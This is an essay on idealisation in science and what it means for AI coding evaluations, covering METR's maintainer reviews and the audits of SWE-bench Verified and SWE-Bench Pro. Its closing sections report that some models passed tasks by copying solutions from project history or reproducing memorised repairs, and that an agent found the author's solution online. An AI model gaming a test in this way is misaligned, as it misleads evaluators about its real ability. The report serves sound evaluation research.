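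In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking got around the problem by proving theorems about singularities without solving the equations. The theorems don't assume symmetry, but they do assume some general conditions, such as that energy is never negative, and the existence of a "trapped surface", from which even outgoing light is bent inwards. It was still unclear whether trapped surfaces ever form. In 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed that they do form under general conditions, using a different method that follows the equations forward from a starting state. Nobody had added irregularities to Schwarzschild's smooth sphere, but physicists now had good reason to think that the horizon and the singularity did not depend on its smoothness.

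The black-hole case also shows a weakness in such a check, because a comparison between families relies on a judgement that two models describe the same feature. The theorems define a singularity as a path through space and time that ends, not as a place where gravity is infinite. Luo and Chua argue that the two ideas are continuous because both mark the point where the theory breaks down, but they concede that one can occur without the other. The judgement is even riskier when the comparison crosses subjects. For instance, physicists have argued from the resemblance between gravitational and electromagnetic waves that gravitational waves carry energy, but the resemblance could turn out to be only mathematical.

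The remaining kind of check is whether the gap between a model and measurements keeps narrowing over time. The Bohr atom eventually failed this check. The pattern of the gap can also suggest what is missing. If a planet strays from its predicted path at regular intervals, astronomers should look for a cause that recurs at those intervals. A gap that widens after a refinement is evidence against that refinement. As with early quantum electrodynamics, passing this check supports the model only in conditions like those of the measurements.

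### Stepwise correction in economics

In some economic models, simplifications can be removed separately. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, study three models of competition between a few firms and argue that two are de-idealised versions of the third, the Bertrand model. For a model to count as a de-idealised version of another, they require that it concern the same thing, relax one of the original's assumptions, and include the original as a special case.

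In the Bertrand model, two firms sell identical products, each unit costs *c* to make, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other until both charge *c* and make no profit. This is hard to believe of most real markets with two sellers. A textbook extension places the two shops at opposite ends of a street, with customers living evenly along it. If walking the whole street costs a customer *t* in time and trouble, each shop can charge a little more without losing everyone, and the price settles at

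*price* = *c* + *t*

With a cost of £10 and a *t* of £2, both shops charge £12. If *t* is zero, they charge £10, as in Bertrand's model. An economist can thus relax one assumption, see exactly how it affected the price, and restore it to recover the old result.

Peruzzi and Cevolani conclude that stepwise correction is possible and widely used in economics. Their case study establishes that it is possible, but is weaker evidence that it is widely used, because it covers only three related models from one branch of the subject. Quack (2024) argues in *How Narratives Can Deidealize Models* that their definition is too narrow, because modellers usually change several things at once.

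### Adding a narrative instead of a new model

Quack proposes that economists can de-idealise a model without building another. She examines a paper by David Autor and other economists about why wages are a shrinking share of national income in many countries. In their mathematical model, firms vary in productivity and the market can become "tougher". When it does, business moves to the most productive firms, which pay out a smaller share of their income in wages, but each firm's wage share rises. The overall wage share can therefore fall, rise or stay the same, depending on how productivity varies between firms.

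The economists then tell a story in which globalisation makes markets tougher, weak firms shrink or close, "superstar" firms such as Google and Amazon take over their business, and the wage share falls. To tell it, they choose one of the three mathematical outcomes, put the events in causal order, and interpret "toughness" as globalisation. In Knuuttila and Morgan's terms, the story recomposes and concretises the model without changing its equations.

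This fairly describes how economists use models, but the story contains claims that the model does not support. Markets might have become tougher because of new technology or competition between online platforms. As Quack points out, a more concrete claim is true in fewer situations, so it is easier to refute. Economists who add a narrative therefore need extra evidence for whatever it adds.

### What remains in dispute

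Nobody in this debate thinks scientists can restore everything. Even McMullin, whom the critics treat as the main defender of reversal, wrote of adding complications gradually. Knuuttila and Morgan disagree with Peruzzi and Cevolani about how often economists can correct one assumption at a time. A survey of many published models would do more to settle this factual question than further examples.

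Rice disagrees more deeply with Luo and Chua about what scientists must show when they can't remove an assumption. Rice thinks the assumption can be justified if it makes possible an explanation that nobody could otherwise have. Luo and Chua want some sign that the model's success is not an accident. Their position is stronger, because a false model can also give a neat explanation that is wrong. But Rice may be closer to them than he sounds. To rely on universality, a scientist needs evidence that the model and the real system behave alike, and looking for that evidence is a way of checking the model.

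### A rule for evaluations

None of these philosophers discusses AI evaluations. The rule that follows is a new proposal based on their arguments, and none of them has endorsed it.

- If a simplification makes no difference to the purpose of the evaluation, leave it alone.
- If it matters and the evaluator can vary it alone, keeping the task format, the grader and the scale, refine the evaluation.
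- If it matters and the task format, the grader and the scale all depend on it, replace the evaluation.

The evaluator should ask about the purpose first, because the answer may make the rest of the work unnecessary. To find out whether a simplification can be removed separately, the evaluator can list everything else that would have to change with it, then try the change on a sample of tasks with two or three systems.

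Testing changes one at a time can mislead, as it did with the two corrections to the gas law. Suppose an agent scores 40% in a harness that discards its notes and stops it after ten minutes. A longer limit alone raises the score to 41%, because the agent keeps forgetting what it has done. Keeping the notes alone raises it to 44%, because the agent runs out of time. Making both changes raises it to 60%. An evaluator who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. The remedy is still a refinement, because the tasks, grader and scale stay the same, but the evaluator has to make both changes together.

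Knuuttila and Morgan's point about situating also applies here. If evaluators rebuild a coding test around a bank's old software and approval rules, it becomes more realistic for banks but may become less realistic for a games studio. Greater realism is therefore not a good enough reason to replace a test unless evaluators specify who the new test is more realistic for.

### The rule applied to three faults

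A wrong answer key, such as the one based on a misread chart axis in CORE-Bench, is easy to fix on its own. The evaluator can correct it and regrade every system's saved answers without changing the task or the scale, so the evaluation should be refined rather than replaced. Strictly, a wrong key isn't an idealisation, because nobody chose it, but the same rule applies. One wrong answer in 200 can change a score by only half a point, which might not matter to the present user. Correcting it is still worthwhile when it takes a few minutes, so the advice to leave harmless faults alone should apply mainly to laborious repairs.

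Suppose a benchmark has no time limit, but a company's customers will wait only ten minutes. Adding a limit doesn't require changing the tasks or the grader. If the logs record times, the evaluator can count the attempts that succeeded within ten minutes. A system that repaired 120 of 200 bugs in unlimited time, 90 of them within ten minutes, would score 45% instead of 60%. Both scores come from the same attempts, so the evaluator can report them side by side. The 45% may understate what the system could do under a real limit, because an agent that knows about the limit might hurry. To find out, the evaluator would have to rerun the systems with the limit in place. If a developer has withdrawn the older systems, the evaluator can't extend the trend under the new condition, so for tracking that trend, adding the limit amounts to replacing the benchmark.

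An agency that wants to rule out a dangerous capability has no reason to add the limit, because an attacker can wait for days. Whether a simplification needs refining can therefore depend on who is using the evaluation.

The absence of colleagues is the hardest of the three simplifications to remove on its own. Evaluators write benchmark tasks so that nobody needs to ask anything, so an agent given a tool for asking questions would have little use for it. Scores would barely change, and the evaluator might conclude that colleagues make no difference to software work. For the tool to matter, the tasks have to leave something undecided, such as whether a blank password should also lock the account. The evaluator then has to provide a colleague who knows the answer, make the grader accept different repairs depending on what the colleague said, and decide whether a needless question loses marks.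 The task format, the grader and the scale all change, so a company that wants to know how an agent would work in a team needs a replacement evaluation. A buyer who only wants to know which of two models is better at repairing bugs may need neither the tool nor the replacement.

The rule does not settle every case, as a version that is easier to build shows. The evaluator could remove one fact from each problem statement and have a second model reveal it when asked. The old test programs would still work, and the score would still be the share of tasks passed. Only the task format would change, from a single statement to a conversation. This is a replacement by the definitions used so far, although most of the old test remains. It measures whether an agent asks for a missing fact, which is useful, but not how it handles a colleague who is mistaken or changes their mind. In such cases, the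 evaluator should run the same systems on both versions. If a simple conversion turns one set of scores into the other, the evaluator can treat the change as a refinement with little loss. If the systems rank in a different order, the evaluator should give the new version a new name and start a new series.

### Measuring a system and describing it

The analogy with scientific models is limited because an evaluation measures its target rather than describing it. The ideal gas law describes molecules inaccurately, but a report that a system repaired 120 of 200 bugs is true. The arguments about idealisation apply to the further inference that the system would repair 60% of a company's bugs, which may be false.

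Evaluators have no equation to which they could add a term for a colleague, but unlike modellers, they can run the real system in the setting where it is used and measure what happens. Rice's worry about mathematics that fails without its idealisations does not apply to such a trial, although cost or confidentiality may still prevent it.

Unlike physicists applying the gas law to carbon dioxide, evaluators also study something that changes in response to their methods, because developers adjust their systems to popular tests. If a benchmark always gives complete instructions, developers may gradually tune their systems to them, some more than others. An evaluator who found last year that this simplification made no difference to a ranking would have to check again for this year's systems.

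## Comparing simple and rich scores on the same work

An evaluator who suspects that a simplification matters can often check without building a new test, by regrading a sample of existing attempts against a richer standard. Because the tasks, models and attempts are the same, any difference between the two scores comes from the grading. METR has done this twice for code, with automatic tests as the simple grader and a person's judgement of whether the code was usable as the rich one.

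### Eighteen tasks from two projects

In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The original author of each solution had also written tests for it, which the agent could not see. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent found the author's solution online.

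The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none could go into the project without substantial further work. But only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which is too few to estimate well how often a passing change is usable. Even if half of all passing changes were usable, reviewers would reject all four about 6% of the time.

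The reviewers found that all four changes that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems, but only one had a fault in its core function. The 11 changes that failed the tests had the same secondary faults at similar rates. A pass was therefore some evidence that the code worked, but almost no evidence about the quality of the change's own tests, documentation or formatting.

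METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change usable, about a third of the time the original work took. A change that is unusable as it stands might therefore still save an engineer time. Even an expert's yes-or-no grade would not show this. The estimate is rough because the METR staff who made it had not written the original solutions. Both projects have strict standards, and an agent might do better at a company that cares less about documentation.

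### Maintainers judge 296 changes

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of reported bugs in Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers decided whether to accept each change or ask for more work, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI, and told them to ignore missing tests, a fault that had counted against every passing change in the earlier study. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests.

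After correcting for inconsistent maintainers, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but according to The Decoder, many were for functional errors, such as failing to fix the bug. The gap was similar when METR counted as accepted every passing change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so fussiness about final details does not explain it.

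The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. An evaluator who measured it only on scikit-learn would have badly underestimated it for pytest. Some of this variation may come from differences between reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest had only one each.

### The human-written baseline

Maintainers do not always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. Even excellent work would presumably score about 68% with these reviewers, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Without this correction, the average gap between the two scores is 34.9 points.

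The correction assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good AI-written change as a good human-written one. It also relies on a sample of only 47 changes, so the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would correct the 34% to between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

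The comparison favors the human developers over the AI agents. Human developers can usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the 47 changes in the baseline were the versions that the projects finally accepted. The agents had one attempt and no comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions and feedback could remove many of the faults. A company whose engineers normally send changes back for revision should give the agent their comments and grade its second version as well.

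### Converting a pass rate into an acceptance rate

If an evaluator has graded a sample both ways, a short formula connects the two scores:

rich success = *p*·*q*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*q*₀

Here *p* is the share of attempts that the simple grader passes, *q*₁ is the share of those passes that the rich grader accepts, and *q*₀ is the share of failures that the rich grader accepts. The first term covers acceptable work that the simple grader passed, and the second covers acceptable work that it failed. The evaluator already knows *p*, and needs the more expensive rich grader only to estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀.

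METR's main analysis assumes that *q*₀, the share of failures that are actually valid work, is zero. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes for 27 bugs and found that the tests rejected valid work on only one bug. A *q*₀ of 1/27 would add 1.5 points to the score of a model that passes 60% of tasks. However, METR did not choose the 31 changes at random. The assumption would also be unsafe for a benchmark with a stricter grader, such as the original CORE-Bench. An evaluator should always regrade some failures, because reviewing only passes can only lower the score.

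Suppose *q*₀ is zero, one model passes 60% of tasks and another passes 80%. If the rich grader accepts half of each model's passes, their scores become 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The ranking is unchanged, and the evaluator can keep the simple test and halve its scores. If *q*₀ is above zero but the same for both models, the conversion multiplies each simple score by a factor and adds a constant, and the ranking still holds as long as *q*₁ is larger than *q*₀.

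Now suppose the rich grader accepts only 35% of the second model's passes. Its score falls to 0.8 × 0.35 = 28%, which puts the first model ahead. The order changes whenever the second model's *q*₁ is below 0.375. No single factor can correct the simple score, because each model needs its own. The evaluator would have to use the rich grader on every new model, so they might as well make it the official grader, which means replacing the evaluation.

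In METR's data, the richer score may reverse the ranking of three models. METR calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Based on the automatic tests, the horizons were 39 minutes for GPT-5, 35 for Claude Opus 4 and 31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Based on the maintainers' decisions, they were 2, 4 and 6 minutes, respectively. These estimates are too unstable to establish the order, but a reversal is plausible because METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

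Finding out whether two models need different factors takes many reviews. With 60 passing changes from each model, a difference between 50% and 35% has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 170 passing changes from each. METR's maintainers reviewed between 30 and 63 per model, which was enough to show that the tests overstate acceptance on average but not to give each model a precise factor. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an evaluator would have to measure the factors again for later models.

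### A gap in level or a gap in trend

Scores that are too high may still be usable for tracking progress if the error stays the same from year to year. In METR's study, acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap between the two measures narrowed over time.

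Even a clear difference in points would not prove that the correction factor was changing. If reviewers always accept half of the passes, a rise from 60% to 80% on the tests means a rise from 30% to 40% in acceptance. The gap grows from 30 points to 40, but multiplying the test score by 0.5 still gives the acceptance rate. To check whether the factor is changing, the researcher should compare *q*₁ for older and newer models.

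An earlier METR project compared tasks instead of graders. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated time horizons from 170 tasks and rated the longer ones for "messiness". A task got one point for each of 16 features that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as a changing environment, the possibility of irreversible mistakes, or no way for the agent to check its answer. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

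Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, by about 8 percentage points for each point of messiness. But models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, at least over the narrow range of messiness in the study. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half.

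A calculation in the same paper shows that the distinction matters a great deal for forecasts. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and the paper assumes that horizons double every 218 days. At that rate, models would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon was half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time is twice as long.

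Critics are not satisfied with this defence. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay on the news site Transformer, Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made this its main result because those tasks are the most realistic. He is right that the headline horizons are a poor guide to success at ordinary work. However, the 30% figure does not isolate the effect of realism, because the messier tasks also tended to be longer, and Kwa and colleagues admit that they chose the messiness features partly because they expected models to struggle with them. But even the messier half was tidy compared with real work, so the success rate on real work could be lower still.

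Witkin also argues that errors in the level of the time horizon can distort its trend if they differ between tasks. METR measured the length of most tasks by timing skilled people who were new to them, and he suspects that specialists would reduce the times for long tasks by a larger factor than those for short ones. Suppose a specialist takes 30 minutes on a task that METR lists as one hour, and one hour on a task that it lists as eight hours. A model that advances from the first task to the second has doubled its horizon once instead of three times. If this took 21 months, the doubling time is 21 months instead of seven.

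This argument is logically sound, but the little evidence available points the other way. Kwa and colleagues compared their timings on SWE-bench Verified with estimates for engineers who already knew the code. Newcomers took about eight times as long as the estimates on four of the shortest tasks, but only about 10% longer on two tasks of one to four hours. Correcting for this would make progress look faster, not slower. Six timings are too few to settle the matter, or to support Witkin's stronger claim, in a reply to readers on Transformer, that the graph should not change anyone's view at all.

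Making a task messier can make it easier for a model. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", did not find it because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

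### What makes the richer score the better standard

METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the work that their own projects had already accepted, while the automatic tests return the same result every time. Because the maintainers are less consistent, it isn't clear that their judgment should override the test results.

Scientists had a similar problem with temperature. To mark a scale on a thermometer, they needed a fixed point, which *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, defines as something that always happens at the same temperature. But they couldn't check that it did without a thermometer they already trusted. Water's boiling point, a natural candidate, turned out to vary. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s with two boiling points, one at about 204°F, where water begins to boil, and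 one at 212°F, where it boils vigorously.

The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true boiling point of water by removing whatever seemed to interfere with it. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the dissolved air out. The purified water reached 112.2°C and then boiled explosively. Ordinary water stayed much closer to 100°C, because air in the water and roughness in the pot help bubbles form. Chang explains in *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* that early users of thermometers often got a steady boiling point by not being too careful.

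In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended holding the thermometer in the steam from boiling water instead of in the water, though its members had not agreed on why this should work. According to *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?*, Henry Cavendish had a theory that De Luc doubted, but De Luc accepted the method because the readings were steady. A century later, John Aitken found that steam can cool below its normal condensing temperature if the air contains no dust, so the committee's method had worked partly because unfiltered air contains dust.

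The automatic tests are steadier, but that alone does not make them the better standard, because a steady instrument can still measure the wrong thing. A thermometer in a bucket of melting ice gives a very steady reading, but it does not measure the temperature of the room.

Scientists had more reason to trust a thermometer when different kinds agreed. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an electrical thermometer that he had already compared with an air thermometer. It read −40.5°C, and according to the notes from NYU, six alcohol thermometers all came within half a degree of that. The three methods depend on different physical effects, so they were unlikely to share an error.

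Evaluators can look for the same kind of agreement by having a second maintainer review the same changes, or by finding out how often users later report bugs in the accepted ones. METR's human baseline is a limited check of this kind. It compares the maintainers' decisions with the projects' original ones, but the projects had accepted all 47 changes, so it doesn't show how often these maintainers would accept a change that their project had refused.

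The choice of standard also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If they want to know whether a project would accept a change, a maintainer's decision is very close to the outcome itself, so even a noisy measure of it is more relevant than a precise measure of something else. But maintainers are imperfect judges of whether code works, and good tests may catch faults that they miss when reading it. A functional test could therefore be the better standard for an agency worried about cyberattacks, which has little reason to care about documentation or style because an attacker's code only has to work.

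A maintainer's judgement, like the steam point, may depend on conditions that people take for granted. METR notes that projects may change their standards as AI agents write and review more of the code. An evaluator who records only that maintainers accepted 40% of changes may therefore not be able to compare this figure with one from two years later.

### Rein on realism and detail

On episode 47 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, David Rein described a trade-off between realism and detailed understanding. Rein is a METR researcher who worked on the time-horizon paper. A simple, systematic test can isolate one skill, but it may be hard to say what the result means for real work. A success on a real software task is easy to interpret, but a failure could have many causes. Rein leans towards realism because he doubts that narrow tests will ever show clearly what AI models can do, given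 how inconsistent the models are.

Daniel Filan, the host, told the story of the boiling point and suggested that capabilities might behave in the same way, with many small irregularities combining into a regular pattern. Rein, who had not read Chang's book, liked the idea. The analogy is a useful warning against assuming that a purer test must be better, but it is not evidence about AI. Dissolved air steadies the boiling point for a physical reason, and adding disorder to an evaluation could just as easily make its results less steady.

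Rein also concedes that people disagree about what counts as realistic. One of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because in all of them the agent is told what to do and a program scores the result. In real work, deciding what to do is often much of the difficulty. Two evaluators could therefore add "realism" to the same test and measure different things.

Grading the same attempts both ways keeps some of the detail that a realistic score alone would lose. In METR's study, the tests and the maintainers' reasons together show that many attempts went from failing the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to passing them with the newer Claude Opus 4 and being rejected only for code quality. The maintainers' decisions alone suggest little improvement, because they accepted hardly more of Opus 4's changes. A company that could tidy up the code itself would have good reason to prefer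 Opus 4.

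## SWE-bench: repaired, replaced, and the replacement withdrawn

The automatic tests that METR compared with maintainers' decisions came from SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version of an older benchmark. OpenAI helped make the repairs in 2024. In February 2026 it dropped SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. Most of the problems came from the grading method, which hardly changed over those years even though the tasks changed a great deal.

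### How SWE-bench turns old repairs into tasks

SWE-bench, built in 2023, tests agents on problems that programmers had already solved. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the method. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, users report problems as "issues". To fix one, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review before accepting it. The pull request usually contains the repair and some new tests. For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. It has to pass the new tests without failing any that the old code passed.

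This method takes little effort and uses real bugs, but it assumes that tests written for one repair are fair to every other repair. That assumption fails for an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided to warn people that the setting did nothing, and agreed on the wording while discussing the pull request. The test requires that exact wording, so an agent fails if it makes the setting work or writes the warning in its own words.

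### The repair of 2024

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how far its models could work autonomously, as part of its framework for dangerous capabilities. Impossible tasks would make the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the 2,294 problems, chosen at random. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three rated it 2 or higher on either question or reported another major fault.

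The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% overall, leaving about 540 problems, and kept 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the 500 problems OpenAI selected. An easier set of problems would also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared problems of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen there too. This supports its claim that it had removed impossible problems rather than hard ones. However, some of the discarded problems were solvable. If the 500 are typical of the 31.7% of problems that survived the filter, the survivors account for about 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 points (0.317 × 33.2). The other 5.5 points came from discarded problems, so GPT-4o must have passed about 8% of them. OpenAI accepts that its filter probably removed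 too many problems, which is reasonable when there are problems to spare.

SWE-bench Verified kept the original's task format and unit of scoring, but GPT-4o's score doubled, so new scores could not be compared directly with old ones. The 500 problems all came from the original set, so anyone with saved results for each problem could recalculate older scores. In practice, this made the change close to a refinement. But testers did not always use all 500 problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that Epoch leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its systems, and that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. A score of 75% on 477 problems could mean anywhere from 71.5% to 76% on the full set.

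### The faults that survived the repair

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Another team checked any fault the engineers reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

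In 49 of the 138 problems (35.5%), the tests were too strict about how the agent should write the repair. One of these problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of a program. The task is to make the diagrams show the data types that the programmer has declared. The original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. The tests load this function by name, so an agent can produce correct diagrams and still fail because its helper has a different name.

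In another 18.8% (26 problems), the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, a pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% (seven problems) had various other faults.

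The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score of 80.9%. With 500 problems, the 95% margin of error on a score near 81% is about 3.4 points, so a model that solved every valid problem would have been hard to distinguish from the best model.

The true ceiling is less clear, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Because o3 consistently passed those, they are the most likely to have the opposite fault, tests that accept bad repairs. The figure of 82 is therefore a minimum for the whole benchmark.

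### Signs that models had seen the answers

One of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes was on a problem from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a new option named `edit_only`, which is not among the requirements in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that Django may have added such an option around version 4.1, and the model included it, so knowledge of the project's later history made up for a faulty test.

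OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out any knowledge of the problem. For some problems, all three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5 could see the original repair and might have revealed it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

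This is good evidence that all three models had trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world ability, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The audit is a good reason not to rank the leading models by differences of a few points, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a 40-point gap between an old model and a new one.

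### A replacement with longer tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 problems in Verified require changing only one or two lines. They left out such small edits, and their reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Their 1,865 problems come from 41 projects in several programming languages. They published 731 problems, held back 858, and took 276 from the private code of startups. To discourage AI companies from training on the public problems, they chose projects whose licences restrict reuse of the code. OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than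 in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word.

Deng and colleagues also knew that tests could be too strict. They had people add a list of requirements to each problem and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. These additions would have made the pylint problem fair. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public problems with them and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid solutions. That is probably part of the explanation, but detailed requirements also make a problem easier, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

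The additions also made the tasks less like ordinary requests, which would rarely give an engineer so much help. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a page for a rival benchmark, shows an instruction from Pro of about 6,000 characters that includes about 39 names from the code.

Pro counts as a replacement because its setting is different and its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Leading models that scored over 70% on Verified initially scored about 23% on Pro. But Scale AI still took the tests from the projects' histories, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a correct solution may fail those tests.

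### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure is misleadingly low because Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5 at medium effort, limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort under the same limits, GPT-5 scored 25.9%, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public results page, lists it at 41.8% with no spending limit and up to 250 turns. Measured from 41.8%, the rise is 38.5 points instead of 57, so about a third of the apparent progress came from giving a model more effort and looser limits.

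Some of the rest may come from the harness. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a vendor's comparison of published scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness. On Scale's page, where Scale chooses the harness, the highest score in October 2026 was 61.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Because the two scores come from different models, the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

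### The audit of July 2026

The rise was so fast that OpenAI examined Pro as it had examined Verified. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times in its original code, where they could run the tests and see why models had failed. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers assessed each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1%, to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

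The engineers and the agents named overlapping faults in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little, which let an incomplete repair pass. The engineers gave this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Missing this fault makes models look better than they are.

Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. The engineers also saw only suspect tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would have tested for both problems.

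OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. As in Verified, some tests were too strict and some descriptions omitted something the tests required. Other tests checked too little, and other descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test required two.

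### How a model can pass broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, it must have passed some broken ones, because the sound tasks make up only 70%. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, and the smallest possible overlap depends on which review is right:

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
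| Broken tasks whose main fault is that the tests check too little | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks with other main faults | 26 | 36 |
| Possible score on the sound tasks alone | 73–100% | 70–100% |

Tests that check too little are the simplest explanation for these passes, but too few tasks have that fault to explain them all. At least 26 of the passes must have been on tasks with a different main fault. A model may pass an overly strict test by choosing the required name by luck or by following the style of the surrounding code. It may also have memorized the original repair, as GPT-5.2 apparently had with Django.

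A model can also copy the answer. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the solution from the project's recorded history. Evaluators can block this shortcut. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, still included Pro that August, but its developers had altered the test environment to keep agents from finding the answers.

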